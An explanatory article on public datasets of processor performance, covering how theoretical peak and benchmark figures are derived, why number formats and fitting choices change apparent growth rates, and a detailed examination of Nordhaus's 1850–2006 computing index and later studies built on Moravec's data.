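# Public datasets of processor performance and what they show about long-run progress in computing

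## What a processor performance figure measures

Public datasets of processor performance record how fast computers and their chips carry out calculations. The oldest entries describe people working by hand in 1850, and the newest describe AI chips released in 2026. Economists use these datasets to estimate how quickly computing has become cheaper, and forecasters use them to guess how much computing there will be in future years. Some of the figures come from timing a program as it runs. Others come from multiplying a few numbers on a chip's datasheet, and real programs seldom reach those speeds. How fast computing seems to have progressed depends a good deal on which kind of figure one uses and how one fits a trend line to the data.

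### Instructions, cores and clocks

A processor runs a program as a list of small instructions, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another place in the list. Older records give performance in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). But the amount of work in an instruction varies, and one chip may need four instructions for what another does in one. Records of scientific and AI computing mostly use floating-point operations instead, which are additions and multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. The machine stores these numbers as digits plus an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), with the prefixes giga (a billion), tera (a trillion), peta (a thousand trillion) and exa (a million trillion).

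A chip runs in cycles timed by a clock signal, and at 2.5 gigahertz it goes through 2.5 billion cycles a second. A core is a unit that can run its own list of instructions, and each core can start a few instructions per cycle. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in laptops and servers, has from a few cores to a few hundred, each good at running varied code quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) gives most of its area to thousands of simpler arithmetic units that do the same step on many numbers at once, as drawing images and training neural networks both require. GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other chips designed for AI are all types of accelerator.

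From these parts one can work out the theoretical peak, the most arithmetic a chip could do in a second:

peak FLOP/s = cores × clock rate × operations per core per cycle

A hypothetical chip has 64 cores running at 2.5 gigahertz, and each core can do 32 floating-point operations per cycle. Its peak performance is 64 × 2.5 billion × 32 = 5.12 trillion operations a second, or 5.12 TFLOP/s.

Two processor cores can have the same peak of 32 operations per cycle but reach it in different ways. NHR@FAU's *PTfS 2025 Tutorial* (2025), a student exercise from a German computing centre, calculates the peak for a 52-core CPU running at 2 gigahertz. Each core completes two instructions per cycle, and each instruction does a multiplication and an addition on eight 64-bit numbers at once. That makes 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 operations per core per cycle, or 3.328 TFLOP/s for the whole chip. The University of Jena's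 *Microbenchmarks* also gives 32 for a core of Nvidia's Grace CPU, but that core completes four instructions per cycle, each on four 32-bit numbers.

The peak performance of a GPU is calculated the same way, but from different components. *peak flops*, by the supercomputing engineer Glenn K. Lockwood, shows the calculation for Nvidia's H100, which has 528 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Each core does 1,024 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so at 1.83 gigahertz the chip's peak is about 989 TFLOP/s.

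TOP500, which ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, describes theoretical peak performance in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as a "paper computation" and an upper limit, like a speed of light for the machine. A slide in Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes it more bluntly as "The fastest a machine can run without software or data."

Even a peak calculated on paper depends on which clock rate is chosen, because modern chips vary theirs with heat and load. Nvidia's A100 can run at up to 1,410 megahertz. According to Lockwood, Nvidia used to calculate the peak of A100 supercomputers from 1,305 megahertz, the rate the chip could sustain during the ranking's test, while the manufacturer HPE/Cray used the base rate of 1,095. Using the lower rate makes the machine look more efficient, because its measured speed is then closer to the calculated peak. A listed peak can also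 be too high. In a mailing-list post, *Theoretical peak performance of DGX A100*, Bederián (2021) broke down the listed peak of Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas, as 8,008 nodes × 56 cores × 32 operations × 2.7 gigahertz. To do 32 operations per cycle, those chips must use their widest instructions, and when all cores do so, they slow to between 1.8 and 2.4 gigahertz. The attainable peak was therefore 11% to 33% below the listed one.

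### Precision

A peak performance figure means little without the number format it applies to. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant digits. FP32 keeps about seven digits and FP16 about three, while FP8 and the 4-bit formats are even less precise. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. Simulations of weather or aircraft often need FP64, but neural networks can work with much less precision.

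The performance gap between number formats is now very large. The research group Epoch AI uses the A100, from 2020, as the worked example in its guide to chip specifications, and NVIDIA publishes the same kind of figures for Rubin, its 2026 GPU. The 8-bit integer figure for Rubin comes from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet.

| Number format | A100, TFLOP/s | Rubin, TFLOP/s | Rubin ÷ A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
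| FP64 | 9.7 | 33 | 3.4 |
| FP32 | 19 | 130 | 6.8 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 310 | 4,000 | 13 |
| 8-bit integers (trillion operations/s) | 620 | 250 | 0.4 |
| FP8 | none listed | 17,500 | – |
| 4-bit | none listed | 35,000 | – |

Over six years, performance rose 3.4-fold in FP64 (23% a year), but by other measures it rose 13-fold or fell by more than half. Using the fastest format listed for each chip gives a 56-fold rise, or 96% a year. These figures are all valid, but they measure different things, and a dataset with a single "performance" column can easily mix them.

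Nvidia's FP64 performance has stopped improving. The trade site HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that Rubin is slower at FP64 than the four-year-old Hopper generation. Nvidia also quotes 200 TFLOP/s of emulated FP64, in which tensor cores combine low-precision steps into a high-precision result, but HWCooling does not consider this fully equivalent to native FP64.

Rubin's headline number, 50,000 TFLOP/s, is higher than anything in the table because it is a "sparse" figure. Sparsity means the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern. On the H100, Lockwood explains, two of every four values are zero and Nvidia doubles the quoted speed, although the chip does no more arithmetic. "Dense" figures exclude the speedup from sparsity and are safer to compare.

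### Why real programs run slower

Memory is usually the first obstacle. Suppose the invented chip can move 400 gigabytes a second to and from memory, and its task is to add two long lists of 64-bit numbers. Each addition reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one, so it moves 24 bytes. The memory can therefore feed 400 ÷ 24, or about 17 billion additions a second, which is 0.3% of the chip's 5.12 TFLOP/s. The general rule is:

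attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

Engineers call the last quantity arithmetic intensity, and Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts* explains how they plot it against speed to see which limit applies. A program must perform 12.8 operations per byte before the invented chip's arithmetic units become the bottleneck.

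A processor also falls short of its peak when each step needs the result of the one before, because extra arithmetic units then go unused. The lecture slides *How to get peak FLOPS (CPU)* use a loop that repeatedly multiplies a number and adds a constant, and each pass takes at least four cycles on their example CPU. At that rate, the invented chip would use one core and do half an operation per cycle, which is 1/4,096 of its peak. Large machines must also pass results between processors over a network. On simple Ethernet, all messages share one wire, and TOP500 warns that this strongly limits the speed of its test.

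That test is Linpack, which solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It is a kind task. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations on n² stored numbers, so a bigger problem means more work per number fetched. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the record holder in 2005, solved 1.77 million equations at once and so did over a million operations for each number in the matrix. A second test, HPCG, works on matrices that consist almost wholly of zeros and does very little arithmetic per number. Here are four of the machines with results for both in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), in petaflop/s:

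| Machine | Peak | Linpack | Share of peak | HPCG | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,735.8 | 2,198.4 | 80% | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821.1 | 1,809.0 | 64% | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980.0 | 1,012.0 | 51% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537.2 | 442.0 | 82% | 16.0 | 3.0% |

El Capitan has the highest peak speed and LineShine the highest measured speed, and the order of the top ten was unchanged in November (TOP500, 2026). El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but 9% faster on HPCG. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* says that Linpack does not capture a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

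Software also affects measured speed, sometimes more than a new machine would. The historical tables in TOP500's answers include the NEC SX-2, a one-processor supercomputer of the 1980s with a peak of 1,300 million operations a second. It reached 46 million on a 100-equation problem with a standard program that testers may not alter, and 885 million on 1,000 equations with any program the tester chose. IBM's ASCI White went from 4,938 billion operations a second in 2000 to 7,226 billion in 2001 with the same 7,424 processors, on a larger problem. A dataset of measured speeds would record that as 46% growth in one year.

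### One task or many

A processor performance figure can measure how soon one job finishes (speed) or how many jobs finish per hour (throughput). The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body that maintains standard tests for CPUs, scores the two separately, both relative to a fixed reference machine. In SPEC's throughput example, the reference machine takes 638 seconds to run one copy of a program that plays the board game Othello. Another machine runs four copies at once in 294.95 seconds. Each copy finishes 2.2 times as fast, but the throughput score is 4 × 638 ÷ 294.95 = 8.65 because it counts all four copies.

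Adding cores raises throughput almost automatically, but it speeds up a single job only if someone can split that job into parts that run at the same time. In the Linpack tables, for example, the best result on problems of any size rose 2,254-fold between 1993 and 2006. The best result rose only 4.5-fold on the fixed 100-equation problem, which is too small to share among many processors.

### From a list of speeds to a growth rate

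When something grows by a steady percentage, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Researchers therefore plot the natural logarithm of performance against the date and fit the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. With t for the year and P for performance, the line is ln P = a + g·t, and its slope is

g = Σ(t − mean t)(ln P − mean ln P) ÷ Σ(t − mean t)²

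The slope g is the logarithmic growth rate. The record Linpack speeds in TOP500's table run from 124.5 billion operations a second in 1993 to 280,600 billion in 2006. A line through the 14 yearly values has a slope of 0.599, which converts as follows:

- Yearly growth is e^0.599 − 1, or 82%.
- The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.599 = 0.693 ÷ 0.599, about 1.16 years or 14 months.
- The time to grow tenfold is ln 10 ÷ 0.599 = 2.303 ÷ 0.599, about 3.8 years.

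Some authors would report this slope as "60% a year", meaning logarithmic per cent, and others as 82%. The two measures hardly differ at low rates (0.05 is 5.1%), but a reader who took 60% here for an ordinary percentage would wrongly calculate a doubling time of nearly 18 months. Doubling every two years is 0.347 a year in logarithmic terms and 41% in ordinary ones. Logarithmic rates can be added together, unlike ordinary percentages. If performance grows at 0.30 and price falls at 0.05, performance per dollar grows at exactly 0.35.

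The choice of years can affect the growth estimate as much as the method of calculation. The same table also has entries for 1991 and 1992, when the record holders had one and four processors respectively. Including those two points raises the fitted growth from 82% to 94% a year. Joining the first point to the last instead of fitting all the points would give 110%.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which products are included. Suppose a maker sells two chips, with scores of 100 and 50. Four years later it sells four, with scores of 400, 100, 50 and 50, because it has moved into cheap devices. The best score has doubled every two years. A line fitted to the logarithms of all the scores shows a doubling every eight years, because their geometric mean has risen only from 71 to 100. A fit to each year's best product tracks the technical frontier, while a fit to all products tracks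 a typical product and also reflects changes in what companies choose to sell.

One weakness of best-of-year series is that they depend on very few machines. Japan's Earth Simulator held the Linpack record from 2002 to 2004, so it counts three times in the fit above. Counting each record only in the year it first appeared gives 86%. The difference is small here but could be larger in a shorter series.

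### Kinds of public record

The public records differ mainly in who produces the numbers and whether anyone checks them.

- Historical compilations join old measurements, manuals and estimates into one long series. They are the only way to reach back before about 1980, and they need some assumption to compare a mechanical calculator with a microchip.
- Audited benchmark results come from a fixed set of programs with written rules. SPEC has other members review results before it publishes them on its site.
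- Rankings such as TOP500 list the leading machines at regular dates and leave out everything below the cut.
- User uploads come from people who run a test program at home or at work. There are a great many of them, and nobody controls the conditions.
- Specification catalogues copy peak speeds, memory and prices from manufacturers' documents. Epoch AI's *machine learning hardware* covers over 180 accelerators this way, with many blank cells. The sources themselves can shift: the NVIDIA datasheet for Rubin, marked preliminary, gives a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, and the company's product page gives 19.2.
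- Estimates of sales and installations try to say how many chips exist and where, which no speed test can reveal.

In October 2017, the forecasting research group AI Impacts listed the sixteen public collections it knew of in *Computing hardware performance data collections*. They include TOP500, Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD graphics chips, five historical compilations, the PassMark and Geekbench test sites, and Asteroids@home, a research project that runs on volunteers' computers and publishes their speeds. The list has no audited results or sales estimates.

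Several entries carry warnings. Geekbench changed its test between versions 3 and 4 but kept the score names, and one of the compilers recalled that scores for identical hardware differed by about a factor of five. Intel's export-compliance documents listed the same "FLOP" number for different processors from different years. The engineer Karl Rupp named those documents as a source for his dataset, but AI Impacts could not find his figures in them.

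Three of the five historical compilations were already unavailable, and AI Impacts could offer only articles that discussed them. The page for roboticist Hans Moravec's dataset, perhaps the oldest and best known of all, was down. The links to Rieber and Muehlhauser's data appeared to be broken, and John McCallum's would not load.

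## Nordhaus's record of computing from 1850 to 2006

The Yale economist William Nordhaus included much of Moravec's and McCallum's data in a larger record. He wanted to compare the computer boom of the 1990s with earlier progress, going back to clerks who added with pen and paper. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) covers 107 devices. The revised draft (2002) covers 187 and has a line of data for each. The journal article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covers 253.

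### Where the figures came from

Nordhaus's index assigns a computing power of 1 to a clerk who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He based these times on Moravec's estimates, his own trials and a 1909 booklet from Burroughs, which made adding machines. In the Burroughs test, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a long column of numbers by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. Burroughs sold the machine, so its test may overstate the sixfold advantage.

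The speed of the abacus was harder to estimate, since few people still use one. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. That would make the champion about 4.5 times as fast as a clerk with a pen. But Japanese licensing exams from the 1950s suggest that abacus users at the lowest grade were only about 10% faster than people calculating by hand.

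Eric Weese, also at Yale, searched histories and trade manuals for data on machines from before 1940. He found 32 devices, and Nordhaus considers the price and speed data reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Nobody seems to have compiled better data since. In 2023, a writer on the software blog Shape of Code looked for timings of mechanical computers and could point only to Nordhaus's dataset.

Nordhaus warns of large errors in everything before 1945, and the notes to the 2002 draft show how they arise:

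- Published speeds conflict. For the Atanasoff-Berry Computer, an electronic machine of 1942, one book gives 2 additions a second and another gives 30. More typically, estimates for an early machine differ by up to a factor of three.
- Many machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their users added repeatedly. If a machine worked by advancing a counter, he gave it a memory of one number.
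- Some machines hardly calculated at all. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US census used in 1890, could only count punched cards. It got through 10,491 of them in five and a half hours in a government test, and the 2002 table credits it with nearly ten times the power of a clerk.
- Some prices are guesses. The price of Konrad Zuse's Z1, from 1938, is what it cost to rebuild the machine in 1989. For EDSAC, a Cambridge computer of 1949, the evidence allows anything from £2,500 to $1 million, and Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000.

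In the caption to *Power/cost of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997* (1998), Moravec puts the gain in speed over manual methods between 1900 and 1940 at a thousandfold. Nordhaus puts the best machines before the Second World War at only 10 to 100 times the speed of a clerk. Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, so their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more for much the same machines.

Nordhaus had more data for the years from 1945 on. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories surveyed American computers in 1955 and 1961 and recorded the speed, price and staffing of each. Kenneth Knight of RAND, a research institute, rated machines up to 1966. McCallum's compilation supplied performance figures up to 2003, and Nordhaus evaluated the last few machines himself.

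Moravec's list had little documentation and some errors, so Nordhaus set out to verify all of it from original sources. But nearly half of the 187 entries in the 2002 table still use Moravec's original performance figures, including those for most of the personal computers of the early 1990s.

### The two formulas

No single test runs on a clerk, a tabulator and a PC. Nordhaus therefore used addition times for the oldest devices, formulas for computers up to the 1970s, and benchmarks after that. The first formula is Moravec's:

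power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The numerator is the amount of information each operation handles, in bits. A word is the group of bits that a machine processes as one number, and longer words carry more information. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, explains why memory enters as a logarithm. He reasons that a machine does a lot of computing if its next state is hard to predict. Choosing one of N equally likely outcomes yields log₂ N bits of information. In one microsecond, the PDP-10, a large computer of the time, could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits per microsecond. Doubling the memory adds one bit, so it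 raises the score only slightly.

Moravec called this figure an extreme upper bound, because many different sequences of instructions end in the same state. If the order of a million instructions made no difference, the PDP-10's 27 million bits a second would fall to about 8.5 million.

The constant 6 in the later formula seems to cover the choice of instruction, since Moravec assumed 32 possible instructions and picking one takes 5 bits. Nordhaus counted the full word length in the 2001 and 2002 drafts but only half of it in the 2007 article.

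Knight wanted to go beyond addition and multiplication. He timed five kinds of operation and then counted how often each occurred in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM machines. Nordhaus condenses the result to:

power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

Input-output time is the time spent reading data in and writing results out, steps that often held up business computers. Subtracting 7 from the word length greatly lowers the scores of computers with short words, since going from 16 bits to 32 raises that term from 9 to 25. Memory affects the score far more than in Moravec's formula, because doubling it doubles the score.

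The formula appears this way in the 2007 version. The 2002 draft takes the square root of the whole fraction, so doubling the memory raises the score by 41%. But a machine that does everything twice as fast also scores only 41% higher, which can't be right for a measure of speed. Both versions are best read as simplified forms of a longer formula.

Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* re-examines Knight's ratings using his two published tables, which cover 225 and 63 machines. Knight had used them to test Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that performance rises with the square of cost. For commercial work in the 1950s, the blog's fit gives an exponent of 2.38, close to Knight's 2.18. For scientific work it gives 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92, and nothing the blogger tried lowered it. Knight also didn't say where his rental prices came from.

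The ratings look more reliable when compared with others. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* compares four ways of rating old computers, including Knight's, each applied to over 100 systems. When two methods rate the same machines, the scores fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes. This is encouraging for splicing the ratings together, although multiplying one set of scores by a constant is only correct if the line has a slope of one.

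### Splicing, and a test of the result

Splicing joins two scales using machines scored on both. If a computer scores 10 on an old test and 200 on a new one, multiplying old scores by 20 puts them on the new scale. For the 2002 draft, Nordhaus multiplied Knight's ratings by 22.74, an average ratio he calculated after dropping outliers. For many machines of the 1940s to 1970s, he then took the geometric mean of Knight's rating and Moravec's. The benchmarks of the 1980s used the VAX-11/780 minicomputer as their reference and defined its speed as 1 MIPS. SPEC's tests and some others cover the years from 1993.

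Errors could build up over so many joins, so Nordhaus compared the two ends of the chain directly. His colleague Ray Fair ran a short program on a 1.7 GHz Dell PC. It did a trillion additions of five-digit numbers in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Moravec's formula then gives:

- The clerk's average time per operation is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1 seconds.
- The Dell takes 0.315 billionths of a second to add and 0.6 to multiply, so its average is (7 × 0.315 + 0.6) ÷ 8 = 0.351 billionths.
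- On times alone, the Dell is therefore 46 billion times as fast.
- The top half of the formula is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16 for the clerk, who has five-digit words and remembers one digit. For a Dell with 32-bit words and 256 megabytes of memory, it is 6 + 31 + 16 = 53. This adds a factor of 3.3.
- The Dell's total advantage is 46 billion × 3.3, or about 150 billion.

Nordhaus reports 470 billion for this calculation. The spliced index puts the Dell at 410 billion, and he calls the match extremely close. But the formula he printed does not produce 470 billion. A larger memory can't explain the difference, because each doubling adds only 1 to the sum, which is 53 and would have to be about 164. The test therefore supports the index to within a factor of about three. That is still respectable for an index that links pen-and-paper calculation to a PC, and an error of that size would change the average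 growth rate over 150 years by less than one percentage point a year.

The test compares only the two ends of the record, so it would miss errors in the middle that cancel out, though these could distort the growth rates for single decades. It doesn't check prices. The multiplication tasks also differed, since the clerk multiplied five-digit numbers and the Dell three-digit ones. At 3.2 billion additions a second, the program can hardly have used the Dell's main memory, which usually limits the speed of real programs.

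One link in the series, the conversion from MIPS to the power of a clerk, changed a great deal between versions. The 2002 draft equates one MIPS with 27 million clerks, and the 2007 version equates it with 150 million. The 2002 draft therefore puts a 1.7 GHz Dell at 75 billion times the power of a clerk, less than a fifth of the 2007 figure. The Dell's own rating barely changed, at about 2,760 MIPS. Multiplying 2,760 by 150 million gives 414 billion, so the new conversion accounts for practically the whole revision.

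The exchange rate was revised for good reason. In the 2002 table, the VAX-11/780, from 1978, scores 6.4 based on the two formulas. The VAX-11/785, from 1985, had a 20% faster clock but scores only 1.7 because its rating comes from McCallum. Such a drop where the two sets of ratings meet makes progress around 1980 look slower than it was. The 2007 exchange rate seems to have removed most of the drop.

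### Results

To get a price per calculation, Nordhaus added annual interest and depreciation, each 10% of a machine's purchase price, to its running costs, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before running costs. Running costs can be the larger part of the total, as they are for the Dell in the 2002 table, where the purchase accounts for little more than a third.

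| Gain from hand calculation to 2006 | Factor | Logarithmic growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.05 trillion | 18.3% |
| Power per dollar, after inflation | 7.1 trillion | 19.1% |
| Power per hour of labour | 73 trillion | 20.6% |

A million units of calculation took a clerk 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. The gain per dollar is larger than the gain in power because an hour of the 2006 machine costs less than an hour of the clerk. The gain per hour of labour is larger still because wages rose about tenfold relative to prices. The article's totals aren't entirely consistent. Its abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion, and its conclusion gives a gain per constant dollar of about 2 trillion.

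Growth of about 20% a year was not typical of any period, however. Nordhaus fitted the logarithm of price to the year for 235 devices, with a line that could bend in 1945 and every ten years after that:

ln price = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + …

Each "years since" term is zero before its date, so the slope in any decade is the sum of all the coefficients up to and including that decade's. For 1955–65, for example, the slope is −0.006 − 0.445 + 0.026 = −0.425. The last two columns here give the slopes as ordinary growth and doubling times for performance per dollar.

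| Period | Logarithmic fall in price a year | Growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years |

The break in the 1940s is the firmest result. A statistical test puts it in 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well, and the rate before it can't be told apart from zero. The median device had 18 times the power of a clerk in 1900–39 and 118,000 times in the 1950s, so pre-war errors of a factor of three, or even ten, do not threaten this finding.

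Few clerks would have noticed the early gains, because workshops worldwide had built only about 690 calculating machines by 1880, and sales did not rise sharply until the 1890s. Nordhaus tried a version of the arithmometer, the best-known early model, and gave up after an hour without completing an addition.

The slowdown is less certain. Nordhaus dates it to the 1970s, although his coefficients put it in 1975–85. The change in growth rate in 1975 is only borderline statistically significant, while the acceleration in 1985 is very clear. In the 2002 draft, which allowed the growth rate to change in 1960, 1970 and 1980, growth was about 30% a year throughout 1960–80. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

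Part of the answer may be that different kinds of machine entered the list. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median device only doubled in computing power and its memory halved, because home computers had joined the mainframes. Some home computers were poor value by this measure. In the 2002 table, a unit of computing power costs over twice as much on a 1983 Apple IIe as on a 1977 Commodore PET.

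Nordhaus and Moravec roughly agree about the later decades. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) reports that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. This agreement only weakly confirms Nordhaus's results, because much of Moravec's data went into Nordhaus's tables.

Nordhaus also compared his index with Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The cost of computing was already falling by 37% a year (logarithmic) between 1945 and 1980, and much of that decline came before the integrated circuit. From 1982 to 2001, by his estimate, computer power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law predicts.

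The economy did not necessarily gain in proportion to the progress in computing. In 1945, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the capital stock, so even very fast progress added little to output. By 2000 their share was 2.3%. Nordhaus also suspects that as calculation got cheaper, people used it for less valuable things.

### When benchmarks disagree

The recent part of the index depends on benchmarks, so Nordhaus and Weese checked several against each other. For 30 PCs on sale between December 1998 and November 1999, they compared scores on SYSmark98, which timed 14 applications including Excel and PowerPoint, with scores on WorldBench, which the magazine *PC World* published. The scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.962 between their logarithms.

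For the same machines, performance per constant dollar rose at a logarithmic rate of 38% a year on SYSmark98 and 24% on WorldBench. Both rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 22 and 19 percentage points, because the data cover only 11 months. But chance in the choice of machines should shift both rates in the same direction, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between them. Nordhaus found differences of up to 17% even when he compared identical programs on identical machines, and the publishers could not explain them.

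Other comparisons agreed more closely. On seven machines with scores from both benchmarks, growth was 67% a year on SPEC and 66% on WorldBench. From 1992 to 2002, WorldBench performance per dollar rose 52% a year, against 62% for Nordhaus's index on a different set of computers. Over the decade, that difference leaves the index 2.7 times as high as the WorldBench measure.

None of these tests weights its tasks by how much they matter to users. SPEC's suite at the time included a program for quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks, that few home users need. In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus already suspected that everyday office programs had sped up much less than scientific ones.

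### Why official prices fell more slowly

Government statisticians also measure computer prices, and their figures fall much more slowly than Nordhaus's. They mostly use hedonic indexes, for which they estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or disk space, and then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features changes. The table compares indexes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) with Nordhaus's. It also includes academic estimates by Paul Chwelos for desktop computers and by Ernst Berndt and Neal Rappaport for personal computers.

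| Index | Period | Fall in real price a year (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| BEA, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| BLS, personal computers and workstations | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Chwelos, desktops | 1990–1998 | 37.2% |
| Berndt and Rappaport, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 38.3% |
| BLS, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
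| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Over 35 years, prices fall by a factor of about 700 at 18.7% a year, and by a factor of 50 million at 50.7%.

Nordhaus offers two explanations. The official indexes price the parts of a computer, and this works only if the price of each part reflects what it adds to performance. From 1999 to 2003, the BLS formula for desktops included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine came with speakers or a ZIP drive, but no benchmark score. Hedonic estimates can also be fragile. In a study of PCs that he cites in the 2002 draft, estimates of the yearly fall in price from 1989 to 1992 range from 9.7% to 36.6%, depending on how the researchers set up the regression.

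He thinks the more important explanation is that people now buy much more than calculation when they buy a computer. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell office PC around it cost $809. The other $591 paid for things like disks, ports, software and assembly, which get cheaper more slowly than processors. An official index averages over the processor and everything else, while Nordhaus divides the price of the whole computer by its computing speed alone.

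He tried to estimate the effect of the extras. If calculation accounts for a quarter of the price of a 2005 computer and all of the price of a 1965 one, leaving out the extras changes the yearly fall in price from 45% to 48%. That correction makes his own figure steeper, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the extras explain. The table has better evidence. When the BLS prices semiconductors by themselves, it finds a fall of 50.5% a year, which is far closer to Nordhaus's figure than to any official index for whole computers.

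### Do changing tasks make the index too low?

Nordhaus thinks that, if anything, his index understates progress. Measuring only simple addition would hardly change the index, he says, because computer power and addition speed grew at nearly the same rate from 1900 to 1978. But the cost of a modern task, such as simulating a car crash, has fallen by even more than the index shows, because nobody could have done it at any price a century ago.

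The second half of the argument is sound, but the Dell test casts doubt on the first. The clerk needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and the Dell needs 0.315 billionths of a second, a ratio of 22 billion. The index gives a ratio of 410 billion. It therefore overstates the gain in addition, the one task every device on the list was meant to do, about 18-fold. Most of this difference must have arisen after 1978, when Nordhaus's comparison with addition speed stops. He was more cautious in the 2002 draft, limiting the claim to the years before 1990 because benchmarks had disagreed too much since then to show which way the index was wrong.

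## Later studies that reused and extended the historical records

Most later work on the long-run price of computing starts from figures that Moravec or McCallum collected. Several studies that appear to confirm Nordhaus independently therefore rely largely on the same machines. Studies of the years after 2000 face a different problem because Intel stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips and the official price index for processors became unreliable.

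### Who took data from whom

In 2006 Koh and Magee published a database on the storage, transmission and processing of information. Its data in many cases go back more than a century, and most of its computing figures come from Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, added data from four hardware websites. They were testing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's statement that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. Clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and growth in memory per dollar was slowing, but they found that MIPS per dollar was still on trend.

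Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used McCallum's data in a 2008 roadmap for simulating a human brain on a computer. Wikipedia's editors kept a separate table of the price of one gigaflop (a billion FLOP/s) in different years.

Later series that copied Moravec's ratings also copied any errors in them. If he rated the machines of the 1940s ten times too low, for example, a true gain of 11 orders of magnitude over 60 years (tenfold every 5.5 years) would look like 12 (tenfold every 5 years) in all of these series. Comparing them with each other would not reveal the mistake, because it tests only the ratings of the newer machines that each author added.

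The same goes for findings about acceleration. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted Koh and Magee's data with a curve that includes steady exponential growth as a special case:

performance = (1 + λ(a + b × year))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ for all six measures they tried, including calculations per second and per dollar. But two exponentials joined at a single break fit about equally well, which is similar to Nordhaus's finding of a break in the 1940s. Both datasets take many of their early machines from Moravec, so the two findings are far from independent. Nagy and colleagues also found an incorrect entry for a 2001 supercomputer, confirmed the error with Magee, and excluded the entry.

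### The 2015 comparison

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four of these studies and measures growth by the number of years performance per dollar took to rise tenfold.

| Series | Unit | Main source | Years per tenfold gain, long run | Years per tenfold gain, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001 draft) | standardised operations | Moravec | about 5 | 4 (1980s and 1990s) |
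| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | Moravec, through Koh and Magee | about 5 | 4 (2000–14) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | McCallum | 5.6 (5.3–5.9) | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s on Linpack | McCallum | 7.7 (6.5–9.2) | no estimate |
| Wikipedia | theoretical FLOP/s | its own list | about 4 | about 3 (1997–2015) |

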